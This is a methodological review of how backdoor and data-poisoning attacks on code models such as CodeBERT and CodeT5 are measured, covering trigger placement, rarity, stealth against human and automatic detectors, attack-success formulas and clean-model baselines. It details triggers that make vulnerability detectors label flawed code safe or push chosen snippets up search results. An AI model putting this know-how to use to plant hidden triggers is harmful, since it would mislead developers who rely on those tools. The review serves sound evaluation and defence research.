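A model can take only a limited number of tokens (words or parts of words), and anything beyond the limit is lost. For defect detection, Chen and colleagues (2025) used default settings that limited CodeBERT to 400 tokens. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi limited one of their two model types to 128 tokens in training.

Whether the trigger survives depends on its position. A statement at the start of a function or a changed function name survives, but a declaration after a random statement or a variable that appears only near the end can fall beyond the limit. The second model type that Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi used, code2seq, samples paths through the syntax tree, so it could miss part of a trigger anywhere in the function.

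Losing triggers would distort both the poisoning rate and the attack success rate (ASR). If an experimenter poisons 200 of 10,000 training functions and a quarter of the triggers fall beyond the limit, the real poisoning rate is 1.5%, not 2%, and 50 functions have a false label but no visible trigger. If a quarter of the test triggers are also lost, even a perfect backdoor can activate on only 75% of the test functions.

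A trigger at the start of a long function can push the end of the function past the model's input limit, and the lost part may contain the vulnerability. If the model then answers "safe", it may be because the vulnerable code is missing, not because of the trigger. Comparing its answer with that of an unpoisoned model on the same input would reveal this. Truncation can also remove the trigger itself, so experimenters could count how many triggers remain afterward to avoid testing on inputs that have lost theirs.

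### Measuring rarity

Li and colleagues measured rarity by counting the clean test functions that already contained a trigger. None contained their changed identifiers, while 2.67% contained "cf". This is a sensible check against accidental activation, but a trigger absent from one test set may still be common elsewhere.

Ye and colleagues use a much larger collection of public code, The Stack. They measure pattern prevalence, the share of examples that contain a pattern at least once, and treat anything below 10% as rare. In C code, 88.4% of examples declare a variable in one statement and give it a value in another, but only 1.5% contain a name that starts with an underscore.

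To test whether prevalence matters, Ye and colleagues trained CodeBERT on Devign with two naming patterns as triggers and varied how many unpoisoned examples contained each pattern. Attack success fell as prevalence rose, and the average ASR was below 50% when 60% of the unpoisoned examples contained the trigger. This makes sense, because many training examples then pair the trigger with a correct label. But Ye and colleagues give no correlation coefficient for prevalence, and two naming patterns are a narrow basis for a rule about 25 patterns of code.

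Their other results suggest that being rare is not enough to make a pattern an effective trigger. The table compares the ASR of four patterns, all rare in C, on defect detection with 1% of the training data poisoned.

| Pattern | Prevalence in C code | ASR on Devign |
|---|---|---|
| Names starting with an underscore | 1.5% | 97.3% |
| `for` loop with its parts rearranged | 1.7% | 77.4% |
| `i = i + 1` | 1.7% | 29.4% |
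| `i += 1` | 0.4% | 25.0% |

The rarest of the four performed worst. But a common pattern can also succeed. Declaring variables and assigning their values separately, a pattern found in 88.4% of C examples, reached an ASR of 100% on BigCloneBench, though it may be less common in Java, the language of that corpus. In their list of chosen triggers, Ye and colleagues label BigCloneBench as C++ and Bugs2Fix as Python, although both are Java, so it is unclear which prevalence figures they used to select triggers for these two datasets.

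### Measuring how quickly a model learns a trigger

The second measure from Ye and colleagues, trigger sensitivity, comes from a short training run on poisoned data. It uses the model's loss, a number that is high when the model's outputs are far from the ones in the training data. If L₁ is the average loss on the poisoned examples after the first pass over the data, and Lₖ is the average after pass k (usually the second or third), then

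trigger sensitivity = (L₁ − Lₖ) ÷ L₁.

A fall in loss from 0.50 to 0.05, for example, gives a sensitivity of 0.9. A negative value means that the loss rose.

Sensitivity correlated strongly with ASR across 15 triggers on each of two tasks. The coefficient was 0.84 for clone detection (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 0.94) and 0.79 for defect detection (0.47 to 0.93). But two array patterns with the same sensitivity of 0.11 in defect detection had ASRs of 84.6% and 25.5%, and a pattern with a sensitivity of 0.72 in clone detection never succeeded.

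One conflicting result makes the first correlation less certain. For a suffix trigger in clone detection with 1% poisoning, the table of correlations lists an ASR of 3.90%, but another table in the same paper lists 99.65%. Changing only that figure to 99.65%, for one of the 15 triggers, lowers the correlation from 0.84 to about 0.61. The trigger's sensitivity score might also need correcting, so 0.61 is not a better estimate.

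It is also unclear how well sensitivity predicts ASR. The measure is meant to use a few early passes from a longer training run, but the whole run in this experiment lasted only three passes. A score from the second or third pass therefore largely describes how well the finished model fits its poisoned examples, so its association with a high ASR is unsurprising. A stronger test would score triggers early in training and compare the scores with the ASR after much longer training, preferably on a different model.

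### Triggers that nobody planted

Even a rare trigger can affect a model that nobody has poisoned. Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on clean data, then searched for variable and function names that would change the models' outputs. They call these names natural backdoors. The search repeatedly adjusts the parts of a name to push the model towards a chosen output.

In defect detection, the names they found changed UniXcoder's answer from "vulnerable" to "safe" for 73.8% of functions. UniXcoder is a pretrained code model comparable to CodeBERT. The figure was 57.2% for CodeBERT and 9.9% for CodeT5. In summarisation and repair, where the goal was to swap a word or symbol for its opposite, most success rates were below 10%.

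These names are not always natural in the everyday sense. For example, `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice` made CodeBERT miss a vulnerability. "Choice" does not appear in the Devign corpus and "Token" appears in only two examples, so a programmer is unlikely to type the full name by accident. Chen and colleagues (2025) found about 27,000 C files on GitHub that contain all five words, though not necessarily in one name. A more natural example is `filename`, which appears in 3.66% of their Python functions from CodeSearchNet. In one search, renaming `path` to `filename` moved an insecure function from sixth place to second.

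These names resemble adversarial examples, but Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that they differ because they reflect biases in the training data. To test this, they calculated how often each token occurs with the target, and called a token biased if the result was more than three standard deviations above the average. All six CodeBERT triggers they examined for search and summarisation contained at least one biased token. Removing a biased token weakened the trigger much more than removing other tokens did.

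This is good evidence that bias contributes, but biased tokens worked only slightly better than random ones when the researchers used them without the rest of the trigger. The analysis also leaves out defect detection, the task with the highest success rates, so ordinary adversarial weakness remains a plausible explanation for those results.

Under either explanation, tests of planted backdoors need a clean model for comparison, even when the trigger is a rare name. Models split names into parts, so a name that never occurs in clean code can still contain parts that influence the model.

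### Judging stealth

To judge how well a trigger is hidden, researchers ask people to find it, run automatic detectors, or measure how much it changes the code.

Sun and colleagues asked six computer science undergraduates to find poisoned functions. They taught three of them about backdoors in images and the other three about backdoors in text. For each attack, the students examined 100 functions, 25 of which contained a trigger, and each group decided by majority vote. The students easily found the grammar-based logging code, with F1 scores of 0.87 and 0.98 for the two groups. For BadCode, the scores were between 0.35 and 0.46.

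Those low scores are close to what someone with no skill could get, since marking all 100 functions as poisoned would give an F1 of 0.40. The students' precision was slightly better than guessing. Between 38% and 55% of the functions they flagged for BadCode were poisoned, compared with 25% of the whole set. They also knew that some functions contained triggers, whereas a developer reading ordinary code would probably not be looking for any.

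Ye and colleagues ran a similar study with 20 participants, using 50 functions for each trigger. Dead code was again the easiest to spot, with F1 scores of 0.84 and 0.92, and rewritten code was the hardest, at 0.39 and 0.48. AFRAIDOOR was easier to spot than a plain suffix, even though its designers had optimised it to avoid detection. Some of the names it generated did not fit the surrounding code.

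The detection rates for the harder triggers differ only slightly. In the group that had learned about image backdoors, the rate was 42% for rewritten code and 50% for the suffix. The paper gives the poisoned share as both 25% and ten functions out of 50, which is 20%. The detection rates are consistent with 12 poisoned functions per trigger, in which case the gap of about eight percentage points is a single function.

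Automatic detectors can miss triggers that people notice. Sun and colleagues tried two that look for unusual groups in a trained model's internal representations of code. Neither found more than 33% of the poisoned examples for any trigger, including the logging code that students had recognised easily. These detectors depend on what the model has learned from the trigger, and even a conspicuous line may leave little trace in the model if the backdoor is weak. That may explain the result for the logging code, which raised the ranking of functions only modestly.

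The similarity between the original and altered code also does not always match how hard a trigger is for people to find. In an example from Sun and colleagues, BadCode changed two leaves of the syntax tree, while the logging code added a large subtree. Rewriting a loop would also be a large change by that measure, yet participants in Ye and colleagues' study found rewritten code the hardest to spot.

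Sun and colleagues also compared CodeBERT's representations of functions before and after adding BadCode's trigger, and found similarities above 0.99 out of 1. A model can still respond differently to two versions with such similar representations. When Chen and colleagues (2025) added natural triggers to Devign functions, the similarity was 1.00 to two decimal places in every layer of CodeBERT, but natural triggers changed up to 57% of the model's answers in their tests on the same task.

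## Measuring success on defect and clone detection

A defect detector has only two possible outputs, so even an unpoisoned one often gives the attacker's target label by mistake. Part of the attack success rate (ASR) is therefore ordinary error, as in the example in the first section. Clone detection can have the same problem, but models make this mistake far less often on BigCloneBench.

As a result, two papers can report the same ASR for backdoors of very different strength. To interpret an ASR, a reader needs to know which test examples and formula the researchers used and, most importantly, how often an unpoisoned model predicts the target label on the same inputs.

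### Which test examples count

Most studies test the trigger only on examples whose correct label is not the target. Lee and colleagues use functions labelled vulnerable and pairs labelled clones, and *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (2024) restricts its tests in the same way. Adding safe functions would inflate the ASR, because "safe" is already their correct label. If 47% of the test functions are vulnerable, Lee and colleagues' error figures imply that an unpoisoned CodeBERT would label roughly 70% of all triggered Devign functions "safe".

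Lee and colleagues write that their restriction makes the ASR reflect the trigger rather than the model's general tendency to predict the target. Their measurements support this for clone detection, where an unpoisoned model predicts the target for about 8% of the eligible pairs. On Devign, an unpoisoned model predicts the target for between 51% and 63% of the eligible inputs, so the restriction alone does not isolate the trigger's effect there.

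Li and colleagues choose eligible examples by the model's answer instead of the dataset's label. They run the poisoned model on clean test functions, keep those it classifies as defective, add the trigger and count how many answers change. Some of the functions they keep will be false alarms. By the same rough calculation, false alarms make up about a third of the functions that CodeBERT flags on Devign. When the trigger changes the answer for a false alarm to "safe", the experiment counts a successful attack even though the new answer is correct. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026), which studies models outside code, avoids this by keeping only inputs that the backdoored model classifies correctly without the trigger.

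An attacker could also put the trigger on examples of both labels and reverse each label, so that vulnerable functions are labeled "safe" and safe ones "vulnerable". Hussain and colleagues tried this for defect and clone detection but dropped it because the success rates were "drastically lower". They give no figures.

Low success rates are expected on Devign because the backdoor requires the model to give the wrong answer, which it can only do reliably if it can identify the right one. If a detector is right 63% of the time and reverses every answer when the trigger is present, the attack succeeds on 63% of inputs. An unpoisoned detector with the same accuracy would score 37%, because its ordinary errors also count as successes, so only 26 points separate a failed backdoor from a perfect one. Low accuracy can't explain the result on BigCloneBench, where Hussain and colleagues' clean models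 are about 97% accurate. The cause there may be that the model has to learn an output that depends on the input, which also made dynamic targets hard for Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi.

### How the formula changes the score

The usual formula, given in the first section, is the share of triggered inputs that receive the target. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, uses it, as do Lee and colleagues and *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*. *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models* calls the inputs in the numerator "flipped" but selects them by their dataset label, so a vulnerable function that the model already classified as safe without the trigger still counts as flipped.

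The systematic review by Chen and colleagues gives a stricter formula. An input counts as a success only if the poisoned model gives the target with the trigger and a clean model did not give it for the original input. The denominator is still the whole test set, so even a perfect backdoor scores below 100% whenever the clean model mistakenly gives the target for some inputs. If a clean detector misses 56% of the vulnerable functions, the highest possible score is 44%. The review's verbal definition, just before the formula, describes the usual version, so a paper that cites the review for its metric could be using either version.

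Other researchers keep the same formula but also measure a clean model. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) proposed reporting the difference between the poisoned and clean text models' ASR on the same triggered test set. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) makes the same comparison for non-code models.

The example from the first section shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a test set has 500 vulnerable functions. Without the trigger, the clean and the poisoned model each call 100 of them safe, and both still call those 100 safe when the trigger is added. With the trigger, the clean model calls 110 functions safe in total, and the poisoned model calls 450 safe. The table also gives the scores for a poisoned model on which the attack had no effect and for one with a perfect backdoor.

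| Measure | No effect (110 safe) | Example (450 safe) | Perfect backdoor (500 safe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 22% | 90% | 100% |
| Li and colleagues: changed answers among functions the poisoned model first flagged | 2.5% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Chen and colleagues: successes the clean model had not already given, out of all functions | 2% | 70% | 80% |
| Difference from the clean model | 0 points | 68 points | 78 points |
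| Share of the possible gain | 0% | 87% | 100% |

The last row divides the difference by the room that the clean model left:

share of the possible gain = (ASR − clean-model reference) ÷ (100% − clean-model reference).

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement in the same way. This measure is the easiest to compare across tasks because it is the only one that runs from 0% for a failed backdoor to 100% for a perfect one regardless of the model's quality. It assumes that the poisoned model would have made about as many ordinary errors as the clean one.

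Li and colleagues' formula comes close in this example, but a function's eligibility depends on the poisoned model, so two attacks on the same test set may be scored on different functions. If a backdoor also activates without its trigger, the affected functions are excluded without lowering the ASR. The formula also counts answers that any inserted line would have changed as backdoor successes, which accounts for the 2.5%. Chen and colleagues' formula has the same problem, because it uses the clean model's answer to the original input rather than to the triggered one.

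Shen and colleagues found that the correction can be very large. Some attacks on text models use a writing style as the trigger, for instance by rewriting a sentence as poetry. Clean models already gave the target for 79% to 91% of such inputs. On a hate speech dataset, a poisoned BERT (a widely used text model) gave the target for 90.0% of inputs with the poetry trigger and a clean one for 88.6%, so poisoning added 1.4 points. By contrast, when the trigger was an inserted word, clean models gave the target for less than 10% of inputs and poisoned models for all of them.

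Shen and colleagues attribute clean models' high attack success rates (ASRs) partly to rewritten sentences that no longer resemble the training data, and partly to rewriting that changes a sentence's meaning so that the target label becomes correct. The second cause should matter less for code, since adding an unused line does not repair a vulnerability. They call the overestimate significant when the clean model's ASR is more than a quarter of the poisoned model's. By that rule, every Devign result in Lee and colleagues' paper needs correcting, but the results of their successful attacks on clone detection do not.

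### A test with a clean-model reference

Lee and colleagues studied whether an attacker can use fewer training examples by choosing them carefully. Their method, trigger-neutralized counterfactual scoring (TNCS), ranks candidate examples by how much the trigger alone changes a scoring model's support for the target. They compared it with random selection and with four methods from image research. The main experiments all used CodeBERT as the victim model and covered defect detection, clone detection and code repair.

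Each task had five kinds of trigger: an always-false conditional, dead code drawn from a grammar, an always-true assertion, a renamed function and a number rewritten as an expression. The poisoning rates were 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.5% on Devign (21, 65 and 109 functions) and from 0.07% to 0.23% on BigCloneBench (56 to 184 pairs). Lee and colleagues chose these rates after a preliminary search for the range in which the choice of examples matters most. For each setting, they trained five models with random selection and three with each of the other methods. For each trigger, they also measured how often an unpoisoned model predicted the target label on the same triggered test set.

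With the always-false conditional at 0.1% on Devign, random selection reached an average ASR of 60.6%, compared with a clean-model reference of 56.7%. Poisoning therefore raised the ASR by 3.9 points, or 9% of the maximum possible gain of 43.3 points. TNCS reached 70.7%, a gain of 14.0 points, or 32% of the maximum. The gain from TNCS is 3.6 times that from random selection, although its ASR is only about a sixth higher.

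The table repeats the calculation for all five triggers on Devign at 0.1%.

| Trigger | Clean-model reference | Random: ASR | Random: gain (share of possible) | TNCS: ASR | TNCS: gain (share of possible) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-false conditional | 56.7% | 60.6% | 3.9 points (9%) | 70.7% | 14.0 points (32%) |
| Dead code from a grammar | 55.8% | 58.3% | 2.4 points (6%) | 73.9% | 18.1 points (41%) |
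| Always-true assertion | 50.8% | 57.4% | 6.6 points (13%) | 61.1% | 10.3 points (21%) |
| Renamed function | 63.4% | 89.2% | 25.8 points (70%) | 92.8% | 29.4 points (80%) |
| Number rewritten as an expression | 58.1% | 53.8% | −4.3 points (none) | 61.3% | 3.2 points (8%) |

With TNCS, the assertion and rewritten-number triggers have almost the same ASR, about 61%, but the assertion's gain over its reference is three times as large because its reference is lower. Each trigger needs its own reference, since a single one for the whole dataset would not have shown this difference.

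The negative value in the last row is probably noise, since the five runs had a standard deviation of 5.7 points. But it exposes a flaw in the metric proposed by Shen and colleagues, which takes the absolute value of the difference and so would turn a 4.3-point loss into a gain of the same size.

Noise also affects the worked example. The five runs with random selection had a standard deviation of 7.0 points, so their average gain of 3.9 points has a standard error of about 3.1, and the true gain could easily be zero. The 14.0-point gain with TNCS is almost five times its standard error, so it is very likely real. The ten-point gap between the two methods is about 2.4 times its standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive with eight runs in total.

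Lee and colleagues mark a result as showing no clear backdoor unless its average exceeds the reference by more than the reference's standard deviation. This rule does not account for variation between the poisoned models. For the always-false conditional, the reference's standard deviation is 0.14 points, so the 60.6% result easily exceeds the threshold. On clone detection, one of the image methods also exceeds it with an ASR of 8.96%, although the reference is 8.02% and the poisoned runs varied by 1.7 points. A test that used the spread of both models would have marked this result as showing no clear backdoor.

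The advantage of TNCS shrank as the number of poisoned functions grew. With 0.5% of functions poisoned, random selection reached 93% with the conditional trigger and TNCS reached 97%. On clone detection, TNCS was the only method that worked with every trigger. Among the image methods, PFS reached at least 98% with all three dead-code triggers but stayed near the reference when the trigger was a rewritten number. RD stayed near the reference with both the rewritten number and the grammar-based code.

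The paper also tests whether the selected examples still work when the attacker's scoring model differs from the victim. With CodeT5 for scoring and CodeBERT as the victim, the ASR on Devign fell by 2.3 points for the conditional and 3.0 for the rewritten number. With the roles reversed, it changed by at most 0.6 points. However, the paper reports no clean-model reference for CodeT5 as the victim, so we can't tell how much of the 89% ASR that random selection reached with the rewritten number is due to the backdoor and how much to ordinary error.

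### What a single run would hide

The variation between runs is much larger on clone detection. With the always-false conditional in 0.10% of the training pairs, random selection reached an average ASR of 60.2% with a standard deviation of 38.4 points. Lee and colleagues don't publish results for single runs, but the average and standard deviation imply that at least one of the five runs had an ASR below 31% and at least one reached about 80%. A researcher who trained only one model could therefore have reported either a weak attack or a strong one.

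For the renamed function at the same poisoning rate, the average was 80.1% and the standard deviation 40.1. Because ASR cannot exceed 100%, these figures imply that one run ended near 8.5%, close to the clean-model reference of 8.0%, and that the other four averaged about 98%. The backdoor took hold almost completely in four runs and not at all in the fifth, so no run came near the average. In such cases, the share of runs in which the backdoor took hold would be more informative than a mean, and a list of the individual results would be better still.

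Three runs are too few to rule out failures of this kind. If a backdoor fails in one run out of five, all three runs will succeed about half the time. The 98.2% average for TNCS with the renamed function, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points, therefore does not by itself show that TNCS is more reliable than random selection. The full set of 15 clone-detection settings is stronger evidence, because the standard deviations for TNCS are all too small for any of the 45 runs to have failed completely.

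Lee and colleagues chose poisoning rates at which success was uncertain, so their results vary more than they would at higher rates. With 0.23% of the pairs poisoned, random selection of the grammar-based trigger averaged 99.6% success with a standard deviation of 0.4. Repeated runs matter most in studies of how few poisoned examples are enough.

### Code repair, where the reference is almost zero

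The same study's code-repair test largely avoids the problem of ordinary error. An attack succeeded only if the model's output exactly matched one fixed piece of faulty code containing an infinite loop. Lee and colleagues applied the trigger to a 15% sample of the test set, about 875 functions. They did not measure a reference rate on an unpoisoned model, because such a model has practically no chance of writing that exact code.

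With the always-false conditional in 0.20% of the training examples, random selection averaged a 57.8% success rate. Nearly all of that is due to the backdoor, while the backdoor accounts for about four points of the slightly higher 60.6% on Devign.

| Trigger | Random, 0.20% poisoned | TNCS, 0.20% poisoned | Random, 0.30% poisoned | TNCS, 0.30% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-false conditional | 57.8% ± 30.2 | 84.8% ± 10.9 | 98.2% ± 1.1 | 98.7% ± 0.3 |
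| Dead code from a grammar | 48.3% ± 24.1 | 61.3% ± 21.1 | 88.6% ± 9.2 | 90.4% ± 9.9 |
| Always-true assertion | 73.4% ± 31.8 | 78.1% ± 28.5 | 97.5% ± 2.4 | 99.3% ± 0.5 |
| Renamed function | 50.7% ± 35.7 | 87.7% ± 8.9 | 94.5% ± 9.1 | 99.8% ± 0.1 |
| Number rewritten as an expression | 56.3% ± 27.3 | 73.0% ± 4.5 | 87.1% ± 7.8 | 91.4% ± 7.5 |

TNCS had the higher average in all 15 settings, including five at 0.25%. Several of the gaps are much smaller than the spread between runs, and for the assertion at 0.20% the two methods are nearly the same. TNCS's consistent lead across settings is better evidence of an advantage than any single gap.

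Requiring an exact match counts an attempt as a failure if the model writes the infinite loop but changes one token around it, so the ASR may slightly understate how often the output is harmful. A reference near zero also doesn't rule out that the poisoned model writes the faulty code for inputs without the trigger. Only the false trigger rate (FTR) would reveal that.

### High success rates without a measured reference

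Li and colleagues report that CodePoisoner succeeds 98.3% of the time on average with 2% of the training data poisoned. The average covers four kinds of trigger, two victim models per task and three tasks. The success rate averages 96.9% for defect detection, 98.1% for clone detection and almost 100% for repair. Each figure is the mean of three runs, but the paper gives no standard deviations.

The results table has a row for each unpoisoned model, with an ASR of 0% in every case, but the paper does not explain how these zeros were obtained. Zero is plausible for repair, where the target is a fixed malicious program. For defect detection, the paper's formula gives zero only if no trigger ever changed an unpoisoned model's answer from "defective" to "non-defective". This is unlikely, since Lee and colleagues' reference values for the same vulnerable functions differ by up to 13 points between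 triggers. Some of that difference is noise, but triggers evidently do change some answers, so the zeros seem to have been set by convention rather than measured.

The lack of a clean-model reference barely weakens the paper's main finding. With dead code as the trigger, the poisoned CodeBERT changed its label to "non-defective" for 99.4% of the functions it had flagged as defective. Even if a tenth of those labels would also have changed in a clean model, the backdoor would account for almost all of the remaining gain. The comparison with weaker attacks is less certain. Inserting the meaningless word "cf" changed 72.3% of the labels on the same model, and it is unknown how many of those would also have changed in a clean model.

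Hussain and colleagues' results on Devign show how much a reference can matter when the ASR is low. Their nine models with renamed variables as the trigger have ASRs from 93% to 99%, so the backdoor clearly works. With dead code as the trigger, the ASRs range from 43% to 87%. The two lowest, 42.9% and 43.6%, belong to versions of CodeT5+ and are below every reference that Lee and colleagues measured for CodeBERT. CodeT5+ has a different reference, so these two models may still contain a weak backdoor, but the published numbers are not evidence of one. The collection includes clean versions of all nine models, and anyone could run them on the triggered functions to check.

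If an attack has two opposite targets, comparing their success rates can show whether ordinary model error explains the results, even without a clean model's ASR. *Multi-target Backdoor Attacks for Code Pre-trained Models* (2023) plants backdoors during pretraining, and the victim then fine-tunes the model on clean data. One trigger is meant to produce "vulnerable" and another "safe". The paper gives no ASR for a clean model and does not specify which test examples were eligible. On Devign, the two triggers reached 99.5% and 98.7% with CodeT5, and 99.5% and 100% with PLBART. Ordinary error can't explain both rates, because a clean model's two rates on the same set of inputs would add up to about 100% if the triggers had no effect, and here they add up to nearly 200%.

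### What "no loss of clean accuracy" means at 63%

Attack papers usually also report that the poisoned model performs as well as before on clean inputs. In Lee and colleagues' study, the unpoisoned CodeBERT classifies 63.1% of Devign's test functions correctly, and the poisoned models' averages range from 62.5% to 63.3%. The largest difference, 0.6 percentage points, is about 16 of the 2,732 functions.

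The skill that the poisoning preserved is weak, however, and probably only about ten points better than always answering "not vulnerable". A drop of 0.6 points is 6% of that advantage. Hussain and colleagues' CodeBERT fell from 63.3% to 60.4% after poisoning with renamed variables, losing nearly a third of its advantage over the constant answer.

Accuracy can also stay the same while the errors change. Suppose poisoning makes a detector miss 100 more vulnerable functions even without the trigger, but also makes it correctly label as safe 100 functions it used to flag. Its accuracy is unchanged, but it is less useful for finding vulnerabilities. An attack whose target label is "safe" could plausibly have this effect.

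The FTR would show the change, rising by about eight points in this example because the test set has roughly 1,300 vulnerable functions. Lee and colleagues report ASR and clean performance but no FTR. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* reports a similar rate, which it calls the false positive rate, but defines it over all clean inputs, including functions for which "safe" is correct. The rate would therefore be of little use for defect detection.

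## Measuring success on code summaries and code search

Ordinary model errors inflate attack success rates in defect detection, but they matter much less for code summaries, because a model can write so many different sentences that it will almost never produce the attacker's by accident. In code search, the model returns a ranked list and the attacker wants a particular piece of code to rank higher, so researchers measure how much its rank changes.

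### Summaries and method names

An attack on a summary or a method name usually counts as successful only if the output matches the attacker's text exactly. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AFRAIDOOR and tested it with two targets. The target for summaries was the sentence about loading training data that Wang and colleagues also used, and the target for method names was "Load data". Each target has the average length for its task, which is 11 words for summaries and two for method names.

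There is good evidence that chance success is close to zero. In *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025), the attack success rate (ASR) was still zero when 0.01% of the training examples were poisoned, so the triggers alone did not produce the target sentence. For method names, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi provide a near-clean reference model. When they removed all or nearly all the poisoned examples and retrained the model, the success rate for "create entry" fell from almost 100% to 0%.

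A chance match is more likely when the target is short or common. "Load data" is an ordinary name for a Python function, so an unpoisoned model should sometimes predict it correctly. Excluding functions with that name from the test would solve this. Chen and colleagues use a looser test in *Securing Code Understanding*, where a summary only has to include a chosen word. A common word could easily appear without any attack, so their success rates are not comparable with those from exact-match tests.

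Two people rarely describe a function in the same words, so exact matching would be a poor test of ordinary summaries. For clean inputs, researchers instead report BLEU, which counts partial overlap. Even so, the unpoisoned CodeT5 in Yang and colleagues' study scores only 18.6 out of 100 on summaries, compared with 46.0 on method names, which leave less room for different wording.

The table compares the two studies' success rates. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi used two older kinds of model, seq2seq and code2seq. Seq2seq reads code as a sequence of tokens.

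| Study and task | Victim model | Poisoning rate | Fixed dead code | Dead code from a grammar | AFRAIDOOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, Java names | seq2seq | 1% | 99.9% | 97.2% | – |
| Same, Java names | code2seq | 1% | 93.6% | 94.6% | – |
| Same, Python names | seq2seq | 1% | 97.8% | 96.9% | – |
| Yang and colleagues, Python names | CodeBERT | 5% | 100% | 100% | 98.1% |
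| Same, Python names | PLBART | 5% | 100% | 100% | 97.0% |
| Same, Python names | CodeT5 | 5% | 100% | 100% | 98.2% |
| Same, Python summaries | CodeBERT | 5% | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| Same, Python summaries | PLBART | 5% | 100% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Same, Python summaries | CodeT5 | 5% | 100% | 100% | 95.5% |

The Java functions come from the smallest code2seq collection, with 489,600 training examples, and the Python functions come from CodeSearchNet. A 1% poisoning rate meant about 4,900 poisoned examples in Java and 4,100 in Python. Yang and colleagues trained on 300,000 Python functions and poisoned about 15,000. With that many poisoned examples, both dead-code triggers reach 100%, so the results cannot show which is easier to learn.

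AFRAIDOOR fails more often on short functions. The functions it failed on averaged 50 tokens, compared with 77 for those where it succeeded. Yang and colleagues attribute this to short functions having fewer names to change. Its ASR therefore depends partly on the length of the test functions, which is much less of a concern for a trigger that adds the same line to every function.

Neither study found that poisoning did much damage to performance on clean data. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's models with a fixed target stayed within 1.1 F1 points of the unpoisoned ones. With 10% poisoned data and a dynamic target, the Python model improved from 26.7 to as much as 29.1. The poisoned copies still contained the correct name after the word "new", so they may have served as extra training data.

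AFRAIDOOR's largest reduction in BLEU was 0.71 points, when CodeBERT's score on code summaries fell from 17.50 to 16.79. The fixed dead code lowered BLEU by 0.31 points on the same task. Yang and colleagues found no significant difference between AFRAIDOOR's effect on BLEU and that of either dead-code trigger, but each comparison had only six pairs of results. With six pairs, a two-sided test of this kind can reach the usual 5% threshold only if all six differences have the same sign.

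### How rank measures work

A code search model turns the query and every code snippet into vectors, then ranks the snippets by how similar they are to the query. A search backdoor needs a trigger in the code and a particular word in the query, such as "file". Researchers call this query word the target word, although it is part of the input. The attacker's desired output is a high rank for the snippet containing the trigger.

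To plant the backdoor, experimenters find training functions whose comments contain the target word and add the trigger to their code. To test it, they take a query with that word, add the trigger to a snippet that originally ranked about halfway down the list, and see where it ends up. Three measures are common:

- Average normalized rank (ANR) = the average, over all test queries, of the triggered snippet's rank ÷ the number of snippets in the list
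- Success at k (ASR@k) = queries that put the triggered snippet in the top k ÷ all test queries
- Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) = the average, over all clean test queries, of 1 ÷ the correct snippet's rank

A lower ANR means a stronger attack. MRR measures clean performance, so a successful attack should leave it almost unchanged.

Suppose an experimenter tests two attacks on four queries, each with a list of 1,000 snippets, and always adds the trigger to the snippet ranked 500th.

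| Query | Triggered snippet, attack A | Triggered snippet, attack B | Correct snippet, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3rd | 90th | 1st |
| 2 | 5th | 95th | 1st |
| 3 | 112th | 105th | 2nd |
| 4 | 280th | 110th | 4th |
| Result | ANR 10%, ASR@5 50% | ANR 10%, ASR@5 0% | MRR 0.69 |

Both attacks lift the snippet from 500th to 100th place on average, so they have the same ANR. Only attack A would get the snippet seen by developers who look at just the first few results. ANR also doesn't account for the length of the list, since an ANR of 10% means an average of 100th place among 1,000 snippets but 2,000th among 20,000.

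### The first search attack

In *You See What I Want You to See*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) attacked three search models, using fixed logging code as the trigger. They used the 457,461 Python functions in their version of CodeSearchNet and chose two common target words, "file", which occurs in about 6.2% of the comments, and "data", which occurs in about 5.1%.

Poisoning every training function whose comment contained "file" lowered the ANR from 50.4% to 4.4% for BiRNN, an older recurrent network. The ANR fell from 48.9% to 7.9% for a small Transformer and from 43.8% to 29.1% for CodeBERT. The ASR@5 was 73.0% for BiRNN, 5.2% for the Transformer and zero for CodeBERT.

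The starting figures come from unpoisoned models ranking snippets that already contain the trigger. CodeBERT's starting figure is 43.8%, but the snippets ranked at 50% before the trigger was inserted, so the inserted code alone moved them up by about six points. Only the remaining 15 points are due to poisoning.

ANR and ASR@5 can change by very different amounts as the poisoning rate rises. When Wan and colleagues poisoned 75% of the "file" functions, BiRNN's ANR was 7.9% and its ASR@5 was 11.1%. Poisoning the rest lowered the ANR by only 3.5 points but raised the ASR@5 to 73.0%.

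They also tested queries without the target word, a check similar to the false trigger rate used for other tasks. Almost no triggered snippets reached the top ten, and BiRNN's ANR rose from 47.9% to 82.7%. The higher ANR means that the trigger pushed code far down the list, although they interpret it as the attack having no effect on these queries. The model had apparently learned to rank triggered code high for queries containing "file" and low for all others.

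### BadCode and its comparison with logging code

Sun and colleagues tested BadCode, which adds a suffix to a name, on the same Python data and compared it with their own rerun of the logging-code attack. The table gives ANRs for CodeBERT when every function for the target word was poisoned.

| Target word | Poisoning rate | Clean-model reference | Logging code, Wan and colleagues | Logging code, rerun by Sun and colleagues | BadCode, fixed suffix |
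|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| file | 6.2% | 46.9% | 29.1% | 34.2% | 10.4% |
| data | 5.1% | 48.6% | 13.8% | 27.7% | 16.4% |
| return | 11.9% | 48.5% | not tested | 26.1% | 13.2% |

Averaged over CodeBERT and CodeT5, BadCode reached an ANR of 11.1%, compared with 27.7% for logging code. Sun and colleagues base their statement that their attack is 60% better on these averages. But for "data", Wan and colleagues' original result of 13.8% is better than BadCode's 16.4%, and the ANR in the rerun was twice as high as in the original. Neither paper reports the spread between repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the 60% improvement would appear in a second attempt.

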